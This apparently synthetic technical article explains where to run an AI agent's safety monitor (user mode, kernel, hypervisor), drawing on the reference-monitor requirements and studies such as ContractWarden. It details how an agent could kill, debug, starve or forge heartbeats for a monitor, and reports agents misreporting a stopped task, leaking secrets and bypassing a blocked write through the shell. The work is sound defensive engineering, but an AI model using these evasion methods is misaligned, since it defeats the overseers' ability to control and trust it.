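# Running an AI safety monitor in the kernel or the hypervisor

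## Privilege levels, and what a monitor has to guarantee

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes, such as commands to run or files to change. A monitor is a separate program that observes the agent's actions and can raise an alarm, refuse an action or stop the agent. The controlled process is the process in which those actions take place, together with every program it starts. If the monitor has the same rights as the controlled process, the agent may be able to end it like any other program of that user. A monitor can instead run in the operating system's kernel or in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, both of which are beyond an ordinary program's reach. How well each protects the monitor depends on how the processor separates trusted code from other code.

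### User mode, kernel mode and memory protection

A processor is always in one of several modes, which determine the instructions it will accept. Ordinary programs run in user mode. The kernel, which shares out memory, processor time and devices among programs, runs in kernel mode. Only code running in kernel mode can change memory protection or control devices. When a user-mode program attempts either, the processor stops it and passes control to the kernel, which usually ends the program.

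Memory protection relies on the memory management unit, hardware that sits between a program and physical memory. ELISA's *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System*, a document on failure modes from a project on Linux in safety-critical products, describes how this works on Arm processors. Memory consists of pages, typically of 4 kB. Programs use virtual addresses, which the unit translates into physical ones using page tables. The tables also record what the program may do with each page, such as write to it or execute its contents as code. An access that breaks these rules triggers an exception, which the kernel handles.

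Each user-mode process has its own page table, so one process cannot access another's memory unless the kernel shares a page between them. But ELISA points out that all kernel threads behave as if they belonged to a single process, and any of them can overwrite any kernel memory mapped as writable. A monitor in the kernel is therefore protected from the agent but not from a faulty device driver.

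### One request to open a file

A program in user mode cannot read a disk by itself. It makes a system call, a request to the kernel to do something that the program may not do. Suppose an agent runs a command that reads a configuration file on a Linux machine:

1. The command calls the function `open`, which, in the form that the Linux man-pages' *open(2)* give, takes a path and a set of flags (read only, for example). Library code places the number of the system call and its arguments in processor registers, then executes a special instruction.
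2. That instruction switches the processor to kernel mode and continues at an address which the kernel fixed when the machine started. The program has no say in where it enters.
3. The kernel copies the path from the program's memory into its own. From here on it works with the copy, so the program cannot swap the path for another one halfway through.
4. The kernel follows the path through the directories and compares the file's permissions with the identity of the user who owns the process. Linux also has LSM hooks here, points at which an added security check can refuse the operation before it happens.
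5. If nothing refuses, the kernel records the open file and returns a file descriptor, which the Linux Programmer's Manual's *open(2)* (2008) describes as "a small, non-negative integer" for use in later system calls. Otherwise it returns an error code.
6. The processor goes back to user mode, and the command continues with the result.

To read the file, the command makes another system call and passes the descriptor instead of the path. The kernel finds the file in its own records.

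The middle of this sequence is the important part for a monitor, because kernel code has to open the file whether the agent uses a built-in file tool, a shell command or a script it has just written. A check in that code covers all three, including the two that a check in the file tool would miss.

### Below the kernel

On many machines, a hypervisor operates beneath the kernel at a more privileged level. It runs virtual machines and controls their memory, processor time and devices. The system inside a virtual machine is the guest, and the system that runs the virtual machine is the host. The guest has its own kernel, which behaves as though it controlled the whole computer. The memory management unit translates the guest's addresses a second time, using tables that only the hypervisor can change, so the guest kernel cannot reach the hypervisor's memory even by rewriting all its own page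 tables. Certain events in the guest also cause a VM exit, which switches the processor from the guest to the hypervisor.

Firmware, the manufacturer's code that starts the machine, can reserve a privilege level below the hypervisor. Arm processors typically start at this level, before any operating system has loaded. ELISA describes a filter on the memory bus that only this secure level can configure. The filter acts on physical addresses, after all address translation, so neither a kernel nor a hypervisor can bypass it by changing page tables.

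The two main processor families number their privilege levels in opposite directions. x86 processors from Intel and AMD have four original levels, called rings 0 to 3, and ring 0 is the most privileged of these. Mainstream operating systems use only rings 0 and 3. More privileged levels were added later, and engineers nicknamed them with negative numbers. Arm's *Learn the Architecture* describes four exception levels, EL0 to EL3, with EL3 the most privileged.

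| Level | x86 | Arm | How software enters it from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| User mode: applications, AI agents | ring 3 | EL0 | – |
| Kernel mode: the operating-system kernel | ring 0 | EL1 | system call (SVC on Arm) |
| Hypervisor | Intel: VMX root operation ("ring −1") | EL2 | hypervisor call (HVC on Arm) |
| Firmware | System Management Mode ("ring −2") | EL3, optional | interrupt on x86, secure mode call (SMC) on Arm |

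### Three requirements from 1972

A privileged position protects a monitor from interference, but the monitor can still overlook things or contain errors. The usual standard for judging monitors comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported a panel's work for the United States Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Earlier defences had tried to keep outsiders away from the machine, but the panel was concerned with a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run arbitrary programs, a description that also fits an agent with a shell.

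The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a check on every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs, against a list of what its user may do. Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that implements it:

- It must be tamper-proof. If the checked program can alter the check, the check is worthless.
- It must always be invoked. Where some programs are exempt, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
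- It must be small enough for an analysis whose completeness someone can assure. Without that, nobody knows whether the first two requirements hold.

The report applied these requirements to a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called the supervisor (the kernel, in today's language), most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware check was not always invoked. The supervisor also fell short as the check itself, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many for a complete analysis, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Anderson made similar criticisms of every other commercial system of the time.

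Designers give up the size requirement most often, and testing does not replace it. The panel had seen teams of hired attackers, then known as tiger teams, break into every system they tried. Anderson argued that even if such a team had failed, the only safe conclusion would have been that the system's state was unknown.

A related term, trusted computing base, covers all the hardware and software whose failure would break the protection, and it is usually much larger than the monitor. For a monitor in the Linux kernel, it includes the processor, the firmware and the rest of the kernel with all its drivers, since any code in the kernel can overwrite the monitor. For a monitor in a hypervisor, it includes the processor, the firmware and the hypervisor, but not the guest's kernel, provided that the monitor does not rely on information from that kernel. Researchers have proved mathematically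 that the C code of seL4, a very small kernel, does what its specification requires, but general-purpose kernels are far too large for such a proof.

Anderson's report already considered both placements. It proposed a "security kernel", a small core containing all the security functions, which could be built into either a new operating system or a hypervisor, a control program that shares one physical machine among several operating systems. The report cited IBM's VM/370 as an example of the second type. It also listed the conditions the reference monitor depends on, including correct identification of users, physical security and working hardware.

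### Two meanings of "the AI process"

A monitor also needs a definite target, and "the AI process" can mean either of two programs. The inference server holds the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and computes the model's output from the text it receives. The agent process, or harness, sends the conversation to the model, receives the reply, and carries out the actions the reply specifies.

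An agent and the model it uses often run on different machines. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, in containers on the researchers' own machines. A local relay connected each agent to one commercial model through the provider's API and kept the access key outside the container. Commands ran and files and session records accumulated inside the container, while the model's weights stayed with the provider.

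If a monitor in the kernel of the developer's machine kills the agent process, the kernel frees the process's memory and closes its network connections. The inference server loses one client but keeps answering the others, because the server and the model's weights are on another computer. The model can also resume the same task, because these agents save each session as a transcript. A new agent process can load the transcript, on this machine or on another one with a copy, and continue the conversation.

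The local kill still stops the model's output from affecting that machine, which may be enough for a monitor that guards a developer's files. A monitor that has to stop the model itself needs authority over the machine that serves the model. If the model server and the agent run on the same machine, one kernel can stop both.

Stopping the inference server leaves the opposite gap, because programs the agent has already started can keep running without the model. Even the agents' own stop functions miss some of these programs. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task, but the task's process kept running under a new parent process. A monitor that tracked only the agent's own process ID would have lost track of that task, which is why the controlled process is defined as the agent process and everything it starts.

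### Operating-system protections that coding agents lack

Li and colleagues did their experiments to support a broader comparison between coding agents and operating systems. A coding agent now does much of what an operating system does. It shares files, processes and network connections among parallel tasks, gives those tasks a fixed set of tools for reaching these resources, and keeps state from one session to the next. The researchers asked which of an operating system's protections coding agents also have. They took a list of 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard textbooks, looked for a counterpart to each in product documentation, source code and research papers, and gave each a verdict.

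| Verdict | Meaning | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | carried over intact | 11 | reading a file |
| Degraded | the agent has the function, but only the model's compliance, or a check that the agent can get round, protects it | 26 | path checks in a file tool |
| Missing | no counterpart found | 65 | a memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | present, but with a different meaning | 14 | an activity log that the agent itself can rewrite |

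Nine of the 116 have an extra mark because they raise a problem that operating systems never had. For example, tokens, the units of text that a model processes, are both a computing resource and a monetary cost. Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, only four are protections, and all four act at the boundary between agent and host.

The figure of 65 has several limitations. For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the verdict rests on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design, with no test. Their thirteen experiments covered 25 mechanisms. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 116 would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate. That rate may not carry over, because the tested mechanisms are not a random sample. The researchers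 picked ones that a run in a container could safely settle, and prioritized those that documentation left open. The count also gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary. It covers only protections inside the agent, so a sandbox around the whole agent does not change any verdict.

"Ring 0" in the paper's title is a metaphor for an agent in which every instruction, whatever its source, carries the user's full authority. The agent process itself runs in ring 3 like any other application, which is why a monitor in the real ring 0 has an advantage over it.

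The argument about prompts depends much less on the counting. Developers often write safety rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. Li and colleagues judge such rules by the three requirements of 1972 and find that they meet none. The model may fail to follow a rule, so the rule is not always in force. The rule reaches the model in the same stream of text as web pages and tool results, and text from those sources can override it. Its effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect well enough to verify. Better wording or training may make violations rarer, but compliance still depends on the model that the rule is meant to restrain.

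The check therefore has to move out of the model, but the experiments show that this is not enough. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but its shell tool had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the file ended up outside the folder, four times after the file tool had blocked the write. In its two more restrictive modes, Codex CLI instead relies on a kernel sandbox, which applies to the process and everything it runs.

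Li and colleagues say that host sandboxes of this kind meet all three requirements, but their version of the third is weaker than Anderson's. They require that someone can check the policy in advance, while Anderson wanted the whole mechanism to be small enough to analyse. A sandbox that depends on a general-purpose kernel meets their requirement but fails Anderson's for the same reason GCOS III did.

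Two of the agents can also use a second model to approve or refuse actions. When the researchers fed these monitors broken replies or none, they failed closed (blocked the action) in all ten combinations, after one to three minutes of retries. But Codex CLI stores its reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write to.

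## How a monitor at the same privilege can be killed, altered or denied processor time

Codex CLI's agent can overwrite its reviewer's verdict because both run under the same user account. Linux does much more to protect users from one another than to separate programs run by the same user. An agent can also disable a monitor under the same account by accident, with a careless clean-up command or a build that uses too much memory.

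### Termination by signal

Programs on Linux can stop one another with signals, which are numbered messages that the kernel delivers. A process can respond to some signals by saving its work before it exits. It cannot catch or ignore SIGKILL, which ends it at once. SIGSTOP suspends a process, which stays in memory but does not run until another signal resumes it.

Under the rule in Linux man-pages' *kill(2)*, a process may send any of these signals if it meets one of two conditions:

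- Its real or effective user ID equals the target's real or saved set-user-ID. A process has several user IDs because some programs act temporarily for another user. In an ordinary program they are all the same, so this condition amounts to "same user".
- It has CAP_KILL. Linux divides the administrator's powers into units called capabilities, and this one overrides the user check.

The rule doesn't depend on what the target does, so a monitor has no more protection than a text editor. A single call can also signal every process that the caller is allowed to signal. If an agent's script uses that call to clean up leftover background jobs, it kills the monitor too, even if nobody knew it was running. Process 1, the first program the kernel starts, is an exception. It receives only the signals it has installed handlers for, so nobody can bring down the system by accident.

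### Termination when memory runs out

The kernel's out-of-memory killer also ends processes when programs need more memory than the machine has and the kernel cannot free enough by other means. Linux gives each candidate a score, roughly the memory the process uses plus an adjustment between −1000 and 1000, and kills the process with the highest score. An adjustment of −1000 exempts a process.

A small monitor scores low and usually survives, but one that runs its own classifier model is in more danger. Suppose the classifier takes 6 GB and the agent's test suite starts 40 processes of 250 MB each. The tests use 10 GB in total, but the kernel scores each process separately, so the monitor has the highest score and is killed first. The agents do little to prevent such a shortage. Besides the missing memory limit, Li and colleagues found no policy for running out of memory and no tool that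 reports memory use in any of the three agents.

### Alteration

A program can also change what the monitor does while leaving it running. The Linux man page *ptrace(2)* describes a system call that lets one process control another and change its memory and registers. Most debuggers use this call to pause a program and inspect its variables. The same access is enough to change a monitor's rules in memory, and the monitor would still appear in the list of running processes.

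The conditions for this access are stricter than for signals. According to the draft manual text in *Documenting ptrace access mode checking*, the caller's user ID and group ID must match the target's real, effective and saved IDs, unless the caller has the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability. The kernel also checks whether the target is "dumpable", which means the system may write its memory to a file after a crash. A monitor can switch this attribute off to keep ordinary debuggers out, as does ssh-agent, the program that holds a user's login keys.

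Many programs do not, and Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes the result as a "particularly troubling weakness". For example, an attacker who takes over a user's chat program can use it to attach to the same user's browser and extract credentials. Yama is a kernel security check that can allow a process to debug only its own children. With that limit on, an agent that launches the monitor as its child can still debug it, but an agent that the monitor launches cannot.

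Secrets are exposed in a similar way. In tests by Li and colleagues, a process running under any of the three agents could read the environment variables of another process of the same user. These variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include access keys. When the researchers asked each agent to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's masked it every time. A monitor that keeps the key for signing its alarms in an environment variable therefore risks letting the agent forge those alarms.

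The monitor also depends on its program, rules and log files. Making them read-only does not protect them from another process run by the same user, because a file's owner can always restore write permission. All three agents in the same tests could write to their own settings files in the mode that bypasses approvals, and Gemini CLI could also do so in its mode for file edits. The tests showed only that the writes succeeded, not whether the agents then adopted the new settings. If a monitor reads its rules only at startup, a change to the rules file may have no visible effect until the next restart.

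### Processor time

A monitor that is running and intact can still answer too late. The scheduler, a part of the kernel, decides which thread runs next on each processor core. (A thread is one sequence of instructions, and a process has at least one.) Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Scheduler* starts from an ideal processor on which *n* equal threads all run at once, each at 1/*n* of full speed. Real cores run one thread at a time, so the scheduler approximates this by always picking the thread that has run least so far. Threads can also have different weights, which gives the general formula:

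share = own weight / sum of the weights of all runnable threads

A thread is runnable if it is running or ready to run, but not if it is asleep, for instance while waiting for a disk. Linux began to replace this scheduler in version 6.6, but its successor, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler*, also aims to give equal shares of processor time to threads of equal priority.

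If a monitor thread shares a core with 99 busy threads of equal weight, perhaps from a large compilation the agent started, the monitor gets 1/100 of the core's time. A check that needs 5 ms of processor time then takes about 5 / 0.01 = 500 ms.

The kernel can also divide time among groups of processes, which Linux calls control groups, and then divide each group's share among its threads. If the monitor has its own group with the same weight as the agent's, it gets half the core and the check takes 10 ms, however many threads the agent starts. The Linux manual page *sched(7)* gives a similar example, in which a video player competing with ten compiler processes gets 50% of the core instead of 9%.

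| Monitor's position on one busy core | Share | Time for a 5 ms check |
|---|---|---|
| Among 99 threads of equal weight | 1% | 500 ms |
| Among the same threads, at the lowest nice priority | 0.015% | 34 s |
| In its own group, weight equal to the agent's group | 50% | 10 ms |
| In its own group, nine times the weight of the agent's group | 90% | 5.6 ms |

The 34 seconds come from the nice value, a priority setting that runs from −20 (high) to 19 (low). Each step changes a thread's weight by a factor of 1.25, so a thread at 19 has about 1/69 of the normal weight. An ordinary program can lower the priority of another thread if both belong to the same user. Nice values only affect how threads in the same group share processor time, so putting the monitor in a separate group protects against this as well.

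Many Linux systems automatically group processes by session, such as one terminal window. According to the Linux man-pages, each new session gets its own group. This helps a monitor in a separate session as long as the agent uses only one, but the agent's programs can open more. With 99 busy sessions, the monitor is back to 1% of processor time. A control group that an administrator sets up for the agent avoids this problem because all the agent's processes share the group's single portion.

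These estimates assume that the monitor always has another check waiting. A monitor that sleeps most of the time gets the processor sooner. LWN's *Completing the EEVDF scheduler* (2024) explains that the newer scheduler keeps a "lag" for each thread, which is the time the thread was entitled to minus the time it received. If one of three equal threads runs for 30 ms, its lag falls to −20 ms and the other two rise to 10 ms. Of the threads with a lag of zero or more, the scheduler runs the one with the earliest deadline, which favours threads that ask for short time slices.

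A monitor that wakes after a long sleep has no negative lag, so it is eligible at once, and with a short slice it can interrupt a thread that is already running. Suppose it completes its 5 ms check immediately while 99 other threads are busy. It was entitled to only 0.05 ms in that time, so its lag is now −4.95 ms, which takes about 495 ms to return to zero at a 1% share. A brief sleep does not cancel this lag. Checks made every half second therefore finish quickly, but continuous checks slow to the rate in the table.

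The stream matters more because an agent that starts many programs at once produces both heavy load and many events to check. The monitor then needs sustained processor time when the least is available. If it falls far enough behind, it can also lose events.

### Remedies that stay in user mode

An administrator can prevent much of this without moving the monitor out of user mode.

| Remedy | Failure it removes | What it leaves |
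|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | signals, debugging and file changes by the agent | memory shortage, lack of processor time |
| Reserved processor time and memory | slow checks under load, death in a memory shortage | signals, debugging, file changes |
| Real-time priority | waiting behind ordinary threads | every other failure |
| Automatic restart | permanent absence after a kill or crash | the gap before the restart, altered files |
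| Heartbeat that fails closed | absence or delay that nobody notices | forged heartbeats, actions before the time limit |

If the monitor runs under its own user account, the agent fails the user check that the kernel makes before letting one process signal or debug another. The monitor's files are also safe as long as the agent cannot write to the directories that contain them, because write access to a directory is usually enough to replace a file in it.

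The same rule prevents the monitor from signalling the agent, so the monitor needs CAP_KILL or another way to stop the agent, such as a control group. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference document on control groups, describes a file named `cgroup.kill`. When someone with access writes "1" to it, the kernel kills every process in the group and its subgroups, including any that are just starting. A new process starts in its parent's group and stays there if the parent ends. Killing the whole group would therefore have killed the background task that Claude Code reported as stopped but left running.

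A control group's processor weight can reserve a share of processor time for the monitor. The weight ranges from 1 to 10,000 and defaults to 100. The kernel divides time only among groups with work to do, so an idle monitor's share goes to the agent, and the reservation adds almost no overhead until the monitor needs it. The weights do not apply to real-time threads, which run ahead of all ordinary ones.

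Protecting the monitor's memory takes more than one setting. A group's `memory.min` value sets how much of its memory the kernel will not reclaim. But if the machine has nothing else to reclaim, the out-of-memory killer still runs, and it can pick the monitor unless the monitor has the adjustment of −1000. A hard limit on the agent's group (`memory.max`) also helps, because when the group reaches that limit, the killer ends only processes in that group. In the earlier example, the tests would fail and the classifier would keep running.

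Someone other than the agent's user has to control these settings. An administrator can delegate part of the group hierarchy to an ordinary user, who can then create subgroups, move processes between them and divide up their resources. Heo notes that nothing inside the delegated part can escape the limits set above it. But if the monitor's group and the agent's group are both inside a part delegated to the agent's user, the agent can rearrange them, so the monitor's reservation has to be set above that part.

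A thread under a real-time policy runs before every ordinary thread on its core. Under the simplest such policy, it runs until it blocks or yields, or until a higher-priority thread preempts it, so an endless loop in the monitor could take over a core. By default, Linux reserves 5% of processor time for ordinary threads so that an administrator can still log in and kill the faulty program.

Deadline scheduling is safer. The monitor might request 5 ms of processor time in every 50 ms, a tenth of one core. The kernel accepts the request only if it fits with existing reservations, then runs the monitor ahead of all other threads and pauses it if it exceeds its allowance. The 5 ms check finishes within 50 ms however many threads the agent runs.

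According to the Linux man-pages, new processes inherit their parent's scheduling policy, so an agent launched by a monitor with real-time priority would receive the same priority and could compete with the monitor for processor time. A "reset-on-fork" flag prevents this. Priority also does not help while the monitor waits for the kernel to read part of its memory back from disk, so real-time programs usually lock their memory in RAM.

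A service manager can restart the monitor after it dies, which shortens the monitor's absence, but an agent can still delete a directory or send a file in the second before the new copy is ready. The new copy also loads its program and rules from disk. If the agent can write to those files, a restart puts the agent's changes into effect, so restarting is safe only if the files belong to another account. The service manager also needs to run under another account, because under the agent's user it would be open to the same signals as the monitor.

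**Heartbeat.** Restarting a monitor when it dies does not help if it is only suspended or too slow. A heartbeat is a message that the monitor sends at regular intervals to a supervisor, a second program that stops the agent if the messages cease. Stopping the agent makes the arrangement fail closed.

The heartbeat message has to show that the monitor works, not merely that it exists. On Linux, a program can use signal 0 to check whether a process exists without sending it anything. A suspended monitor passes this test, and so can one that has exited but is still in the kernel's process table. A heartbeat is better evidence if it comes from the code that does the checks, for example after that code correctly refuses a harmless test action. The monitor should also sign the message with a key that the agent cannot read, or the agent could forge heartbeats.

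The supervisor's time limit determines how long the agent can act unobserved. If the monitor reports every 100 ms and the supervisor stops the agent after 300 ms without a report, the agent can act unobserved for about 300 ms plus the time the stop takes. A synchronous check avoids this gap because each action waits for the monitor's result. Too short a limit causes false alarms. A working monitor with a 1% share of processor time needs 500 ms for one check, so if it reports only between checks, a 300 ms limit would stop the agent unnecessarily. A heartbeat therefore works best with reserved processor time.

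The supervisor can freeze the agent's control group instead of killing it. Frozen processes do not run until someone releases them, so the agent's unfinished work survives a false alarm. But the supervisor runs in user mode, so it needs the same protection as the monitor. Separate hardware can take over its role.

### What the remedies rely on

The kernel enforces all these remedies. It compares the user IDs, divides the processor time, protects the reserved memory and delivers the supervisor's order to stop, so a flaw that lets the agent run code in kernel mode would defeat them all.

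Administrator rights have almost the same effect, without the need to exploit a flaw. An administrator normally holds CAP_KILL and CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which override the checks on signals and debugging, and CAP_SYS_NICE, which removes the limits on changing priorities. The administrator can also rewrite the monitor's files, change the control groups, and switch off the service that restarts the monitor. Many developers work under an account that can run commands as administrator, sometimes without a password. An agent running under such an account can use one command to bypass the protection gained by running the monitor as a separate user.

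A container can reduce this risk, but only if it has its own user namespace, a separate set of user IDs and the rights that go with them. According to the Linux man-pages, a process can use the CAP_KILL capability to signal another process only if it holds that capability in the target's user namespace. An agent can therefore be administrator inside its container and still have no right to signal a monitor outside it. Some container software does not create a user namespace by default.

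## Placing the monitor in the kernel: modules, security hooks and eBPF

The remedies so far leave the monitor in user mode and rely on the kernel to protect it. The monitor, or at least the part that refuses actions, can instead run inside the kernel. Agents' own checks usually run with less privilege. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-source agents, including the widely used OpenClaw, and found that all four control file access at the same privilege level as they process input.

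### Why user mode cannot reach kernel code

A check inside the kernel is normally a function that the kernel runs at particular moments, not a separate process. It therefore has no process ID for an agent to signal, and neither a debugger nor the out-of-memory killer can target it. An agent running in user mode can't write to the check's memory either, because the page tables block user-mode access to kernel pages.

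Some monitors also start a kernel thread, which has a process ID and appears in the process list. Kernel threads ignore signals, including SIGKILL, unless their own code enables them.

This protection covers only part of the monitor. Most kernel monitors come with user-mode programs: a loader that installs the code and its rules, and often a collector that reads and analyses the events recorded in the kernel. These programs usually run with administrator rights, so an ordinary agent cannot signal them, but they can still crash or be killed when memory runs short. By default, an eBPF program detaches from its hook when the process that attached it exits. The loader can prevent this by "pinning" the attachment, or giving it a name in a special file system.

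### The caller runs the check

A hook is a call from the kernel's own code to the monitor's function. When an agent's thread makes a system call to open a file, the thread switches to kernel mode and runs the kernel's code until it reaches the hook, where it runs the monitor's function. Because the same thread runs the check, the check never waits for the scheduler to run a separate monitor thread. The thread must pass through the hook before it can reach the code that opens the file.

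In the earlier example, 99 busy threads left a separate monitor with 1% of a core, so a 5 ms check took 500 ms. An agent that did not have to wait for the result finished its action long before the check ended. The same load also slows a hook, because the thread that runs it gets only 1% of the core. But the file stays closed until the hook returns, so the load delays the agent's own action as well as the check.

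A kernel thread does not have this advantage, because the scheduler treats it like any other thread. At normal priority it would get the same 1%. It suits work that can wait, such as a regular scan for changes to the monitor's memory. If it has to keep up with the agent, it needs a real-time priority or a reserved share, just as a user-mode monitor does.

Hook code must be short because every program that reaches the hook has to wait for it. It can compare a few numbers in well under a microsecond, but it cannot run a language model over a shell command. For a slower decision, the kernel can hold the calling thread while a user-mode program examines the request. Linux's fanotify interface does this for opening files. The action still cannot proceed before the decision, but the decision again depends on a program that can crash or run short of processor time. If that program exits, the kernel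 lets the waiting requests through, so the monitor fails open.

The hook also has to run before the operation. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that can act before or after an operation. Its "block" rules use LSM hooks to stop an operation before it happens. Its "kill" rules use tracepoints, which let a program observe a kernel event but not prevent it, and end the process afterwards. Killing a process just after it starts still prevents most of what it would have done, but killing it just after it deletes a file does not bring the file back.

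### Modules, built-in checks and eBPF programs

An LSM hook is a place in the kernel, while kernel modules and eBPF programs are ways to add code to the kernel. These options overlap because an eBPF program can run at an LSM hook.

*Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, traces the kernel's security hooks to 2001, when the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, an access control system that was then a separate patch to Linux. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, responded by outlining a general framework that any such system could use. The framework became part of the mainstream kernel in December 2003. It supplies hooks, which are calls at critical points in the kernel's code, and space in the kernel's records of processes, files and sockets where a security system can keep its own data, but it enforces nothing by itself. Several systems can use the same hook, and the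 kernel's configuration sets their order.

Smalley and colleagues note that the framework has no mechanism for removing a function once a security system has registered it. That suits a monitor, because the framework gives an attacker no way to unload it. But despite the name "modules", these systems now have to be compiled into the kernel, so adding one means building a new kernel and restarting the machine.

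An eBPF program can be attached to a security hook without rebuilding the kernel. *LSM BPF Programs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives an example for `file_mprotect`, a hook that the kernel calls when a process tries to change the protection of part of its memory. The program first checks the result of the previous eBPF program on the same hook and, if that was a refusal, returns it. Otherwise, it compares the addresses of that part of memory with those of the heap, where a process keeps data it allocates while running. If the part lies in the heap, the program returns the error −EPERM ("operation not permitted") and the kernel abandons the change.

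| | Kernel module | Security system built into the kernel | eBPF program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | all kernel memory | the calling process and the file, socket or other object at each LSM hook | the data at its attachment point, through functions that the kernel permits |
| Whether it can refuse | only by intercepting kernel functions; Linux gives modules no standard way | yes, before the operation | yes at an LSM hook; at a tracepoint it can only observe or kill |
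| How it gets in | an administrator loads it into the running kernel | it starts with the kernel | a privileged program loads it, and the kernel checks it first |
| How it comes out | an administrator unloads it | not while the system runs | it detaches when a privileged program destroys its link |
| What a bug can do | corrupt kernel memory and crash the machine | the same | give wrong answers; the load-time check should exclude invalid memory access |

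The rights needed to load or remove this code are a weakness, because an agent that obtains them can remove the monitor. The monitors in the first two columns also have as much power as the rest of the kernel, so a bug in one can do as much damage as any other kernel bug.

### Checks on data that can still change

A monitor has to check the same data that the kernel uses. A monitor that runs at the start of a system call reads a file's path from the program's memory, before the kernel makes the copy it will use. Another thread of the program can change the path between those two steps, so the kernel may open a different path from the one the monitor approved. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, which *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes as a check that can be invalidated before the system acts on it.

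LSM hooks avoid most such cases because they run later. The kernel calls the hook for opening a file after it has copied the path and followed it to a particular file. The hook receives the kernel's own record of that file, called an inode, which the program cannot rewrite. A monitor that keeps its rules by inode also does not need to know every name of a file, because a second link or a new name leads to the same inode and therefore the same rule.

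A correct decision can also become outdated over a longer period. Suppose a program opens a network connection before it has read anything sensitive, and the monitor permits this. The program then reads a file of customer data, which it is allowed to use locally, and sends the contents over the open connection. A monitor that checks only new connections would miss this.

### ContractWarden, from the gate to the refusal

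*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, presented September 2026) is a monitor that checks network access when a process creates a socket, when it connects, and each time it sends. It consists of eBPF programs on LSM hooks and a privileged user-mode service that sets their rules.

The rules come from a "contract", which assigns one of three settings to every file or directory on a list that a person has drawn up. `allow` adds no restriction. `deny` refuses access. `no_egress` lets the agent use the file on the machine but cuts off network access for any process that has opened it. A language model may propose the settings, but a person confirms each one. A task then goes through these steps:

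1. The service checks the contract and rejects it if a listed file is missing, appears twice or is unknown.
2. A launcher creates a new process for the agent and holds it at a gate. The process waits to read from a file descriptor and has not yet run any of the agent's code.
3. The launcher obtains a pidfd, a handle that refers to this one process even if Linux later gives its number to another. It sends the handle and the contract to the service, which checks who sent them and whether the handle and the process number match.
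4. The service writes the file rules into the kernel, attaches the task's identity to the process, and reads that identity back to confirm that the kernel holds it.
5. The launcher opens the gate, and the agent's program starts. If any earlier step failed, the gate stays shut and the service undoes its changes.
6. The agent tries to open a file with the setting `deny`. Its thread reaches the LSM hook, which finds the rule and returns −EPERM. The file never opens.

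The gate prevents a process from acting before the monitor's rules apply to it. Many monitors attach their rules after a process has started running, and a short script may need only a few milliseconds to act.

The decision in step 6 is simple enough for a hook. Each task has one of 64 bit positions, and a process carries a set of these bits. Each protected file has its own set, which marks the tasks that may not use it. The kernel refuses access if the two sets share a bit:

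refuse if (bits of the process AND deny bits of the file) ≠ 0

Suppose tasks A and B have the bits 01 and 10, and A's contract denies it access to a password file. The file's deny bits are then 01, so B can read the file but A can't, because A shares a bit with it. If B then reads an ordinary file that A has written, B gains A's bit. B's bits are now 11, and from then on the hook blocks B from reading the password file too.

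The `no_egress` mark spreads in the same way. A child process inherits it, a marked process passes it to any file it opens for writing, and any process that reads that file picks it up. Pipes and local sockets, which programs use to pass data to each other, also carry it. The agent cannot remove the mark, even by starting a different program in the same process.

Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties of ContractWarden, each 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. They judged each run by what the system call returned and what happened to the files or the network. To test one property, they gave the service six invalid or deliberately broken set-ups, and the agent's program did not start in any of them. Other properties covered inheritance by child processes, data passed through files and pipes, process numbers that Linux had reused, and four ways of sending data over an existing connection.

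The 570 runs are strong evidence that these behaviours do not depend on lucky timing, but they cover only 19 behaviours, which the researchers derived from their own threat model. One of the tests also confirms that a rule on a directory covers new files up to 31 levels below it, but not at level 32. The researchers then tested ActPlane once on each of the 19 behaviours. It passed nine, failed three, met four partly, did not support two, and behaved differently on one. For example, ActPlane did not check data sent over existing connections, and a refused attempt to create a file left an empty file behind. ActPlane was built for other purposes, so the result describes how far the two systems overlap more than which is better.

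The contract protects only what the person lists, and a person can choose the wrong setting. The agent must not have administrator rights. The monitor does not cover some channels between processes, and it cannot distinguish a process that copied sensitive data from one that only had permission to. A harmless program that opens one marked file therefore loses its network access, and the prototype has no trusted way to restore it. The 64 positions are also a constraint, because the prototype cannot yet safely reuse a position after its task ends, when files may still carry that task's bit. Changes to several rules do not take effect all at once, so a check made during an update may use a mixture of old and new rules.

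### What the hooks cost

Cui and colleagues measured programs that did almost nothing except open, read and close files, which is close to the worst case for a monitor on file access.

| Workload | Virtual machine, without → with ContractWarden | Overhead | Physical machine, without → with ContractWarden | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected file | 14.9 s → 16.6 s | 12.0% | 0.81 s → 1.28 s | 58.3% |
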